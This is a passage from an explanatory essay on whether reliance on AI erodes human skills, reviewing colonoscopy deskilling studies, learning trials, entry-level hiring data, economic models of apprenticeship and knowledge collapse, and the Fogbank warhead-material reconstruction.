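People who do badly in such a test may still have the skill, but they may be used to waiting for the AI's prompts or may not try as hard without it. Others may have lost a skill they once had, which is deskilling. Others may never have learned it, because the AI did the work that would have taught them. In *AI as Teammate*, a paper on medical training, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) call this "never-skilling". They also describe "mis-skilling", in which a learner picks up a faulty version of a skill and believes it is correct.

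Some people do worse without AI than with it even though using it has not weakened their skills. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a study by Wiles and colleagues of consultants without technical training who used AI for data science. Wiles and colleagues compared the AI to an exoskeleton. When the consultants no longer had it, their new abilities disappeared and they returned to their original skill level.

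These differences matter if people are to take the work back from AI. An inattentive expert may need only a reminder to concentrate, while someone who has lost the skill needs retraining and someone who never learned it needs full training. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to measure people's skill before they started using AI, test them without it during the period when they normally use it, and test them again after they had worked without it for a while. No study has yet done all of this.

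### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI tools can now analyse the video and mark suspicious spots on the screen.

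*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. The AI was then on for some days and off for others, so doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with those from the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after the tool arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

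The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent) before the AI was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards.

The 95 per cent confidence interval for this fall of 6.0 percentage points runs from 1.6 to 10.5. The true fall could plausibly have been anywhere in that range, but chance alone is unlikely to explain all of it. The interval accounts only for chance, not for other differences between the two periods. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for differences in the patients, including their age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower.

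The doctors found advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, at almost the same rate as before. They found cancer in six patients before and eight after. Shazia Siddique, a gastroenterologist interviewed in UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, points out that cancers and large polyps are easier to see than small ones. There is no sign that the change harmed patients, although a study with 14 cancers could hardly have detected such harm.

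### What else had changed

The patients in the second period were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of having an adenoma found. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age, but only by sorting patients into those under 60 and those 60 or over, which may not have removed all of its effect. They also did not know why more than a third of the patients had been referred. But the second group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, and that should have raised the detection rate.

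The doctors also became much busier. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the AI arrived to 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with and without it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested that rushed or tired doctors might have found fewer adenomas whether or not they had used AI. The time they spent looking as they withdrew the camera would have been the best check, but the study had no record of it, as Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

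The results with the AI switched on also suggest that something else had changed. The doctors found an adenoma in 25.3 per cent of those examinations, no better than the 28.4 per cent they had managed before they had any AI. Yet Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised detection from 36.7 to 44.7 per cent. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that such trials exaggerate the benefit, because using AI may already have weakened the doctors in the comparison groups. A simpler explanation may be that the new patients or the heavier schedule lowered detection whether the AI was on or off. The numbers are too small to settle the matter, since the drop from 28.4 per cent could be chance.

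Much of the fall came from a few doctors. The five women in the study started at 37.5 per cent and the fourteen men at 25.2 per cent, and both groups ended at 22.4 per cent. The men's fall was small enough to be due to chance. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7 per cent, also had the largest drop. Siddique concludes that the best doctors may have the most to lose. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, regression to the mean. A centre with an unusually good three months has probably been a little lucky, and will tend to do worse in the next three even if nothing else changes.

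According to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, Osmani also questioned whether such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months. This is a good objection to calling the effect deskilling, particularly as the doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI. It is a weaker objection to the idea that they had become less careful. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, and they cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which people's eyes moved less across the image when AI was helping them.

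In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that the doctors might have shifted their attention to other parts of the job, such as making sure they had seen the whole bowel wall, but nobody measured this. In a published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori described their work as "hypothesis-generating", which seems right. The study gives reason to worry that doctors perform worse when AI is available only some of the time, but it is weak evidence that they had lost a skill.

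### Studies that found no loss

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Two other studies of colonoscopy looked for a decline and found none.

Taishi Okumura and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), followed doctors for three years at one Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms. They compared 2,356 examinations with AI to the same number without it, matching the patients as closely as they could. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least a quarter of their patients before the centre introduced AI kept improving in the rooms without it. Those who had started with lower rates neither improved nor declined.

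An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. The doctors may also have improved through ordinary experience over the three years, which could have hidden a small loss of skill.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East point out that doctors in the Japanese study found more invasive cancers without AI than with it, and suggest that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura gives the numbers as 31 without AI and 16 with it, but says differences between the patients are a more likely explanation, since the cancers averaged about two centimetres across and would have been hard to miss. If Henry and East are right, a steady adenoma detection rate is less reassuring, because doctors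 could maintain it while getting worse at finding the growths that matter most.

The Norwegian trial in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the test this question needs. Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers had taken it away. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

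| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced (more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After the researchers adjusted for differences in the patients, these doctors did about as well without AI after using it as they had before, so they had apparently neither learned from it nor lost skill. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed.

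The trial cannot rule out a modest loss of skill. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors' rate after AI runs from about 23 to 31 per cent, and the low end would mean a fall of about five points. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase, and the trial had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect seen in Poland may be temporary and fade once doctors stop using AI. That would explain both results, but their trial did not test it, because nobody measured how well the doctors performed without AI during the period when they were using it. Their unaided performance may never have declined.

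### Learning with the answers at hand

The evidence is stronger on whether AI stops people from acquiring a skill, because researchers can assign learners to different groups at random.

Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 software engineers, most of them junior, who knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several tasks at once. The engineers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half could ask an AI assistant, which was able to write the complete solution. All of them then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

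The engineers who had used AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with 67 per cent for those who had worked without it. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished the task only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance. This was partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The group without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned more.

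The researchers also watched recordings of everyone's screen and sorted the people who had used AI into six groups. Anthropic, the AI company that employs Tamkin, published the results in a summary of the study.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
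| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

People who used the AI to understand the code did about as well as those without it. But the groups were tiny, and the engineers chose how to use the assistant, so the ones who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The quiz also came straight after the task, so the study didn't measure how much either group remembered a month later.

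Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger trial in which they did control how the AI behaved. About a thousand high-school students practised mathematics with an ordinary AI tutor, with a restricted one, or without AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) summarises the results: students with the ordinary tutor did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than those without AI, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam taken alone.

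The restricted tutor used the same underlying model, GPT-4, but gave hints instead of solutions. Students who used it did 127 per cent better in practice and showed no statistically detectable loss on the exam, though some harm may have remained that the trial was too small to detect. Still, the researchers had removed most of the damage by changing only the tutor's instructions and safeguards. A teacher could not have seen the damage from the practice scores, since both groups with AI appeared to be doing very well.

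Other trials have had conflicting results. In a supervised study of 211 students by Contractor and Reyes (2026), access to an AI assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. Students who had asked the AI for explanations gained the most, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it. Barcaui (2025) gave 120 students a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way.

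*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu et al., 2026) reports trials with 1,222 adults. AI improved people's performance while they had it but harmed their performance afterwards by about 0.42 standard deviations. The harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. One experiment tested reading comprehension in 168 people, all of whom had solved a problem of the same kind beforehand. Once the AI was removed, those who had used it solved 76 per cent of the remaining problems, while those who had never had it solved 89 per cent and skipped fewer.

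The participants had probably become less willing to make the effort, and the higher number of skipped problems supports this explanation. It would be strange to call this deskilling, because adults do not forget how to read a passage after a computer helps them with a few questions. The Polish doctors may also have become less willing to make the effort.

All these trials were fairly short. For a longer view, Fan cites a study by Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) of 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform. After the release of ChatGPT, students spent less time on the kinds of problems that AI could do for them. Their scores on later tests fell if the tests were supervised and rose if they were not. This would be expected if students had started using AI to do their practice, but the researchers could not assign students to use it or not, and other things about their schooling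 may also have changed.

Together, the trials provide good evidence that people learn less when AI gives them the answers, and that using it in other ways can avoid this loss. The size of the loss is uncertain. Fan cites a review of 56 studies in which only about a fifth had enough participants to give a reliable result, and warns that journals may be more likely to publish striking effects.

### Brain activity and people's own reports

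Some of the most widely repeated evidence is weaker than these trials. Zhou mentions a 2025 study by Kosmyna and colleagues, who recorded electrical activity in people's brains while they wrote essays. Those using ChatGPT showed the least engagement. That is hardly surprising when the AI does much of the writing, and it doesn't show that their own writing skills weakened. To show a loss of skill, researchers would have to compare how well people write without AI before and after a period of using it.

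Shen and Tamkin cite two surveys. In one by Gerlich, people who often used AI did worse on measures of critical thinking. In the other, by Lee and colleagues, office workers said they put in less effort when they used AI. Neither survey can show that AI was the cause, because people who dislike thinking hard may use AI more.

Some experienced staff say that working with AI has weakened their skills. Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, spent a year with 42 people working in radiation treatment for cancer, where an AI system had begun to draft the treatment plans. Planning became 15 per cent faster, but after some months staff began to say things like "My intuition is rusting", and one specialist admitted to approving plans too quickly. These remarks are a good guide to what researchers should test, but they are poor evidence of how much skill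 anyone had lost, because nobody asked the staff to make plans without the AI and then compared those plans with earlier ones. Many of the staff also feared that AI would sideline them, which might have made them quicker to notice a decline. But people can also miss a real decline, as some American weapons designers did when they stopped testing in 1958.

In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) gave people problems to solve in three surveys over six months at a German institute. Accuracy fell from 95 per cent on the simplest problem to 48 per cent on the most complex, but this only shows that people did worse on harder problems. Each survey had between 21 and 36 participants and no comparison group without AI, and the researchers say that six months was too short to reveal any lasting change in skill.

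### Years of use, and recovery

No study has followed experts for many years while AI did nearly all of some task for them. The Japanese study lasted three years, but its doctors regularly worked in rooms without AI, which may be why they kept their skills. A doctor whose hospital runs the AI in every examination gets no such practice. Studies of ordinary skill decay are a poor guide to how much her skills would decline, because she would still handle the camera and look at the screen every day. She would stop only searching without AI, and nobody knows how fast that skill fades by itself.

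No one has shown that experts recover from a loss of skill caused by AI. To show this, researchers would have to establish that the experts had got worse, then have them work without AI and see whether their old performance returned. American military surgeons recovered their skills after deployment, which gives some reason for optimism, although deployment had interrupted their practice, not AI.

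Studies that switch AI off to find out what doctors can do alone may become harder to justify as the evidence that AI helps patients gets stronger. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a trial covering more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals, in which AI increased detection among doctors at every skill level. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule regular sessions without AI and to record doctors' results with and without it separately. A hospital that does neither will have no data to show whether its doctors' unaided performance has declined.

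## What happens if AI does the work on which beginners learned?

If AI read most of a hospital's scans, the hospital could keep its radiologists and simply stop taking on trainees. Nobody would lose a job, but the profession would slowly disappear. Suppose its members' ages run evenly from 25 to 65, everyone joins at 25 and retires at 65, and recruitment stops. One fortieth of the original members retire each year, so the share still at work after t years is

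1 − t/40

Half of them have gone after 20 years, and all of them after 40.

The profession would lose its ability to train successors years before the last member retired. After 30 years a quarter of the original members would remain, all of them 55 or older. If the job took ten years to learn fully, as American weapons designers thought theirs did, people recruited then would finish training just as their last teachers left. Those teachers might also be out of practice, because AI would have been doing much of their work.

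A partial fall in recruitment does far less damage. If recruitment fell by a fifth and stayed there, the profession would be 10 per cent smaller after 20 years and 20 per cent smaller after 40. By Henrich's formula, a decline of that size would barely affect a large profession.

### Are employers hiring fewer beginners?

The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used American payroll records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. It ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and compared the most exposed two fifths with the rest. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the others. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent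 lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). In July 2025 this gap had been 15 per cent.

Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall. The gap among young workers grew mainly because firms hired fewer of them, rather than because more left. The gap was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it as an aid. This pattern is consistent with AI taking over beginners' work, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the pattern.

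Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other explanations. The gap remained when they excluded technology firms and computing jobs, and when they allowed for remote work and rising interest rates. It shrank when they allowed for how much education each occupation requires, and it was smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data. Part of the gap also opened before ChatGPT's release, as *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) reports. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the exposed occupations were roughly back to their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the end of a hiring boom does not fully explain the later fall.

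Young people also suffer most in any hiring slowdown, because they are looking for a first job. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes an argument that this explains some of the apparent effect of AI. It probably does, but a general slowdown would not explain why young people gained jobs in occupations less exposed to AI.

Evidence from other countries is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study which found that British firms highly exposed to AI had slowed their hiring, particularly of juniors. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites a study by Ando and colleagues of job advertisements in 110 economies, which found that advertisements for exposed occupations fell relative to those for other occupations after ChatGPT's release, but that the fall was not significantly larger for junior posts than for senior ones.

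However, entry-level advertisements may be a poor guide to beginners' chances of being hired and trained, because employers can fill these jobs with experienced people. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports figures from the job site Indeed for May 2026. American entry-level advertisements were down 7.5 per cent on the year, and people with at least ten years' experience sent 30 per cent of the applications for entry-level jobs, more than any other group.

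Some students may be turning away from computing before they apply for a job. According to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), American enrolment in computer and information science fell from the previous year by 12.4 per cent at four-year colleges, 12.3 per cent at two-year colleges and 10.4 per cent among graduate students. Total enrolment hardly changed, and enrolment in health subjects grew by 6.2 per cent at four-year colleges.

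Fear of AI is an obvious explanation, but there are others. MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) describes a bust after years of rapid expansion. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) mentions uncertainty about AI, the cost of college, and new limits on federal loans to graduate students. Limits on graduate student loans can't explain the fall among undergraduates, and high costs should have put off future nurses as well as future programmers. A bust after a boom is harder to rule out. Even a smaller class might be large enough to replace the programmers who retire.

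AI has probably reduced the hiring of beginners in some American occupations, but nobody knows by how much. Even if AI caused the entire 19 per cent shortfall and it lasted forty years, those occupations would shrink by only about a fifth. Recruitment would have to fall much further to threaten the survival of a large profession.

### Learning from the best

Job counts may not reflect a loss of skill, because beginners may keep their jobs but learn from worse teachers. This is the main idea of Ide's model, in which everyone lives for two periods, first as a novice and then as an expert. Each expert's project has N routine tasks. Machines can do I of them, and the expert hires N − I novices to do the rest. A novice becomes exactly as skilled as the expert she worked for.

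Only the better experts find it worthwhile to hire anyone, and each of them trains more than one novice, so every generation is more skilled than the last. In the long run, output is multiplied in each period by

(N − I)^θ

where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when exceptional experts are less rare.

If machines learn to do more of the novices' tasks, output rises at once. This is partly because the machines are better at those tasks and partly because the novices whom the best experts no longer need go to work for other experts who had no novices before. But the best experts then pass on their skill to fewer people. The novices who moved learn less and later have less to teach. Growth slows permanently, even though every novice still has a job.

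Ide illustrates this with a project of 2.7 tasks. Machines do 1 task at first and 1.5 later, so the number of novices per expert falls from 1.7 to 1.2. Machines are twice as productive as novices, and θ is 0.5. The table shows the output his formulas give, scaled so that first-period output without further automation is 100.

| Periods since the change | Output without further automation | Output with it |
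|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 168 |
| 1 | 130 | 184 |
| 2 | 170 | 202 |
| 3 | 222 | 221 |
| 4 | 289 | 242 |

The automated economy starts far ahead and falls behind in the third period. Judging by Ide's discount rate, a period is about ten years, so output would be higher for roughly thirty years before people were worse off. His numbers are illustrative. Whether such automation does harm overall depends on how much weight people give to the future. In this example, it lowers total future output by about a sixth, even after discounting at 4 per cent a year.

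### Why novices can't simply pay for training

A novice who learns from a leading expert will earn much more later, so she ought to be willing to pay for the training. In Ide's model she has no savings and can pay only by accepting a lower wage, which cannot fall below zero. She can't borrow because a bank can't check what she has learned or repossess a skill if she fails to repay. The expert would have the same trouble enforcing a claim on her future earnings.

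Novices exchange their labour for training, and automation makes that labour less valuable. A leading expert may therefore replace a novice with a machine even when the training was worth more than the saving, because the novice has no way to make up the difference.

People can sometimes overcome this obstacle, as many do when they borrow to study medicine or law, often with government help. Ide suggests that governments could subsidise junior posts with good mentors, support training modelled on medical residencies, or tax some kinds of entry-level automation.

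Employers have their own reason not to pay for training, since a trained worker can leave. In *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, Fetzer suspects that Britain's skilled trades have already lost knowledge in this way, as workers became freer to take their skills elsewhere. He gives no data for this.

### When AI gives experts more trainees

AI could also spread skills faster by letting experts supervise more people. If checking a machine's work takes an expert less time than checking a novice's, she can run more projects. For example, a senior engineer who used to run one project with four juniors might need only two juniors per project with AI. If she could then run three projects, she would train six people instead of four.

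Ide finds that this works only if machines are much better than novices at the tasks they take over, and if automating those tasks frees the expert's time. If the novices' remaining work still takes up most of the expert's day, she can't take on more projects. New kinds of work for novices also speed up the spread of skill, and automating a task that taught them nothing does no harm.

He thinks the early evidence on AI fits a loss of good training places better than a gain, and he cites a study in which firms that adopted AI cut junior employment by 9 per cent relative to other firms. But he acknowledges that nobody has systematically tracked where those juniors went instead, and that there are only anecdotes about graduates taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

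The rest of his argument has better support. Economists who entered a weak academic job market started at lower-ranked institutions and were less productive researchers for years afterwards. At one large American company, young software engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code. Where people start seems to affect how much they learn, although neither finding concerns AI.

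### How a community could lose its shared knowledge

People in Ide's example keep getting more skilled, but more slowly. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a community that can lose its knowledge altogether.

In this model, a doctor needs general knowledge about diseases and specific knowledge about her patient. When she works out what is wrong with the patient, she gets an answer she can use at once and adds slightly to what all doctors know, for instance by describing an unusual case to colleagues. This addition is too small to affect her own work, so she makes the effort only for the answer.

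General knowledge also goes out of date, as new diseases and treatments appear. If X measures how accurate the community's general knowledge is, then

1 / (X next period) = 1 / (X + contributions from effort) + loss from change

so people have to keep contributing just to maintain what they have.

When AI gives a doctor accurate advice about her patient, she has less reason to investigate for herself. Her decisions may well improve. But if other doctors also investigate less, fewer of them contribute to general knowledge. As that knowledge declines, doctors are less able to interpret what they find, which makes investigating less useful, so they do even less of it.

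How far this goes depends on the elasticity of effort, which is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1 per cent. The critical value is 4, at which a 10 per cent cut in the reward would reduce effort by about a third.

| Elasticity of effort | Accuracy of AI advice | Where general knowledge ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Any level | One stable level above zero, which is lower if the AI is more accurate |
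| Above 4 | Below a critical level | Either a high level or zero, depending on where it starts |
| Above 4 | Above the critical level | Zero, wherever it starts |

The critical value comes from comparing the effort people make with the effort needed to maintain knowledge when little of it is left. If the stock of knowledge halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, people's actual effort falls only to a half, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, it falls to an eighth, which is too little, so knowledge keeps declining.

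In the middle row of the table, the outcome depends on how much knowledge a community starts with. A community that starts above the dividing line between the two stable levels will build its knowledge back up, while one that starts below it will lose all of it, even if the two have identical people and identical AI. More accurate AI raises the dividing line, so a stock of knowledge that used to be safe may no longer be enough.

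A period of very accurate AI could therefore do permanent damage. Suppose the AI passes the critical level, knowledge declines for a few decades, and people then give up the AI. Knowledge will recover if what remains is above the dividing line that applies without AI. Below that line, even a complete ban on AI will not bring it back, because nobody will find it worthwhile to start learning again.

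This model is the closest economists have come to a formal account of an irreversible loss of knowledge, but the loss is irreversible only in the sense that people don't find relearning worth the effort. Each person weighs that effort against her own reward, and the model has no government that could pay people to learn for everyone's benefit. A real government could pay them, if it noticed the problem and was willing to spend the money.

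### Would people really stop learning?

Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that nobody has measured the elasticity on which all this depends. They expect it to vary widely between occupations. Doctors and engineers have to qualify and can lose their licence or be sued for mistakes, so they would probably keep learning even if AI usually had the answer. The MIT Stone Center, which published the model, calls learning "sticky" in professions with mandatory training. Effort to learn might fall much faster where nobody checks what people know.

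The trials in which AI users later gave up on more problems show that effort can fall, but not how much it responds to a change in reward. An average across occupations wouldn't be enough to answer the question either, since a few important occupations could collapse while the rest were safe.

Another doubtful assumption is that advice about a particular case is worthless to someone who lacks general knowledge. A patient can benefit from the right drug without knowing any pharmacology, and so could a hospital whose AI chose the drugs. If AI also supplied the general knowledge, the community might avoid the harm that Acemoglu and colleagues predict, though its doctors could still forget what they know about medicine.

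### Experts who go on teaching

The people in the model live for one period and all respond to the same incentives. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that real generations overlap. Older experts often teach and correct others because they care about their successors or their reputation, and AI does not remove those motives. Even a few such people would keep adding to general knowledge after beginners stopped, so that knowledge would no longer settle at zero. Robbins wants senior practitioners to have paid jobs checking and correcting what AI produces.

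Her objection holds mathematically as long as there are always some older experts. But those experts were once beginners, and if recruitment stops, the last of them retires forty years later. Her objection is strongest where a profession still trains some newcomers, because a complete collapse is then much less likely.

### When AI makes the discoveries

Kallel and El Louadi also object that AI can add to general knowledge. Their example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Biologists everywhere can use its results.

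In an extension of their model, Acemoglu and colleagues add a steady flow of synthetic data, which AI generates without human effort, to the contributions from people. General knowledge then never falls to zero, though more accurate AI advice still lowers it by discouraging people from learning. By their formula, a large enough flow would keep general knowledge close to its maximum even if people made no effort. They think synthetic data is most useful where a machine can check the results, as in games and formal proofs.

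AI now adds considerably to what is known in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI produced a computer-checked proof refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about how long it takes to solve certain logic problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

It is less clear how much such proofs help people keep their own abilities. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), 25 Fields medalists accepted that AI can solve major problems but argued that the real goal is understanding. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs of OpenAI's result within days, so experts evidently understood it. Those experts had learned their subject before AI could do this kind of work. A later generation might have more theorems but fewer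 people who could follow the proofs.

Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case, because a computer can check a proof. An AI that generated its own examples of nurses' judgements about frightened patients could repeat the same mistakes without anyone finding out, because no computer can check those judgements in the same way.

### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

The number of questions on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT appeared. In a 2024 study described by Kallel and El Louadi, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues measured this fall against similar sites and regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. Acemoglu and colleagues treat the fall as evidence for their model. A programmer who gets a private answer from AI has solved her problem, but the next person with the same problem won't find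 a discussion of it.

Kallel and El Louadi point out that the programmers may still be doing as much thinking in places researchers cannot see, such as private chats and company websites. Outsiders would lose access to the discussion in either case, but programmers would lose much less skill if they were still working through the problems. Researchers can't tell which is happening by counting public questions.

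Programmers may also spend the time they save on harder problems and then share the solutions. If they did this regularly, shared knowledge could grow even as routine questions disappeared. Studies of AI at work have found large gains in speed, but they haven't established whether people use the extra time to produce anything that others can learn from.

### A pause and then a limit

For communities where effort is highly elastic, Acemoglu and colleagues propose a two-stage policy. A regulator would first block all AI advice, so that people had to work things out for themselves and general knowledge could recover. It would then restore the advice but permanently limit its accuracy, if necessary by adding random errors. A community that still had plenty of knowledge could skip the pause. The pause would not help a community whose knowledge had already fallen below the level needed to recover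 without AI.

The best limit on the accuracy of advice is a compromise, since more accurate advice improves decisions today but discourages learning. That limit may be close to the point of collapse. In a very large community with an elasticity above 4, the paper's formulas put the best accuracy at more than 80 per cent of the critical level. A regulator who didn't know the elasticity could easily set the limit too high.

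The proposal also takes no account of harm done during the pause, which few health ministers could defend. Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by average welfare over an unlimited future, and a pause of any finite length would not change that average, however many patients it harmed.

Kallel and El Louadi doubt that anyone could enforce such a limit. No company wants to make its product worse than its competitors', so governments would have to agree on limits internationally, and accuracy is hard to define, let alone inspect. They prefer the model's other remedy, which is to help people share what they learn. Better sharing always helps in the model, and AI could contribute by turning a doctor's notes on a difficult case into a report that others can use. But the accuracy a community can safely tolerate rises only with the logarithm of the number of people who pool their knowledge, so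 each further gain requires a much larger pool.

Professional training rules may be more practical than either. A medical regulator could require trainees to read a certain number of scans without AI before they qualify. They would then have to make some effort, however good the AI became, and no company would have to make its product worse.

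## Can written records and surviving artefacts bring a lost capability back?

If a profession stopped training beginners and its last members retired, anyone who wanted to revive the work would have to start with the papers and products they left behind. Some organisations have tried this, and the best-documented attempt involved a material for American nuclear warheads code-named Fogbank.

### Making Fogbank again

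Fogbank's composition is classified, but its production history is largely public. An American plant made it in the 1980s, and in the early 1990s the government decided to end production and dismantle the plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the weapons laboratories and factories, decided to make Fogbank again so it could refurbish the W76, a warhead carried by submarines.

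By then the agency had lost the knowledge of how to make it, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors. The agency had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who understood production had retired or left. The only part of the plant that remained was a small pilot line for making test quantities.

NNSA recognised the danger and planned to open a new factory at its Y-12 site in Tennessee in March 2005, which would give staff two years to relearn the process before full production. Meanwhile, staff would practise on the pilot line, and scientists would develop a substitute that was easier to make.

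None of this went to plan. NNSA used the pilot line until 2003, then moved the money to other warheads and did not fund more work on the line until 2004. It dropped the substitute almost at once because the Navy preferred the proven material, computer simulations could not yet show that a substitute would behave the same way, and the agency was confident it could make Fogbank because it had done so before. In its own review of another warhead programme, the agency warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

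The factory opened about a year late. Nobody had built a new factory at Y-12 for 30 years, and the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments. The contractor and the agency also disagreed about safety rules, and the manager of the W76 programme had no authority to settle the argument. This left the staff with half the time they had expected.

In March 2007 they found problems in the final batches. NNSA launched an emergency effort called Code Blue but missed its September deadline, and the first refurbished warhead was ready a year late, in September 2008. The trouble added 69 million dollars to the cost, of which only 22 million went on fixing Fogbank. Another 23 million paid for work on the substitute, which NNSA had revived, and 24 million kept the assembly plant on standby, partly so that its technicians would not lose their skills.

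### The missing impurity

The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* summarises an account that Los Alamos published in its weapons journal in 2009. Staff had reconstructed the process for making Fogbank from historical records, but the new material was too pure because modern cleaning removed an impurity that the older methods had left in. The original material had worked only because of that impurity, though its makers had not understood this. Engineers changed the new process to keep the impurity, and NNSA approved the result in 2008.

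Better records might not have helped much, because they could not have included what nobody knew. A retired worker could have answered every question honestly and still not mentioned the impurity. People who wanted to build a TEA laser could at least visit a working one and see where the capacitor went, even if nobody told them its position mattered.

If the old plant had stayed open, its workers would have kept leaving the impurity in without knowing it. If someone had then improved the cleaning, the next batch would have failed, and the workers would have had one recent change to suspect. In 2007 the building, the equipment and most of the staff were new, so almost any difference from the old plant might have been the cause.

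People who took a chemical plant back from AI could have the same difficulty. Over thirty years the AI would probably have changed the suppliers and much of the equipment, so the last manuals written for human operators would describe a plant that no longer existed. The AI's logs might be far more complete than anything written in the 1980s, but they would be records of how a machine ran the plant.

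### Lost knowledge or bad management?

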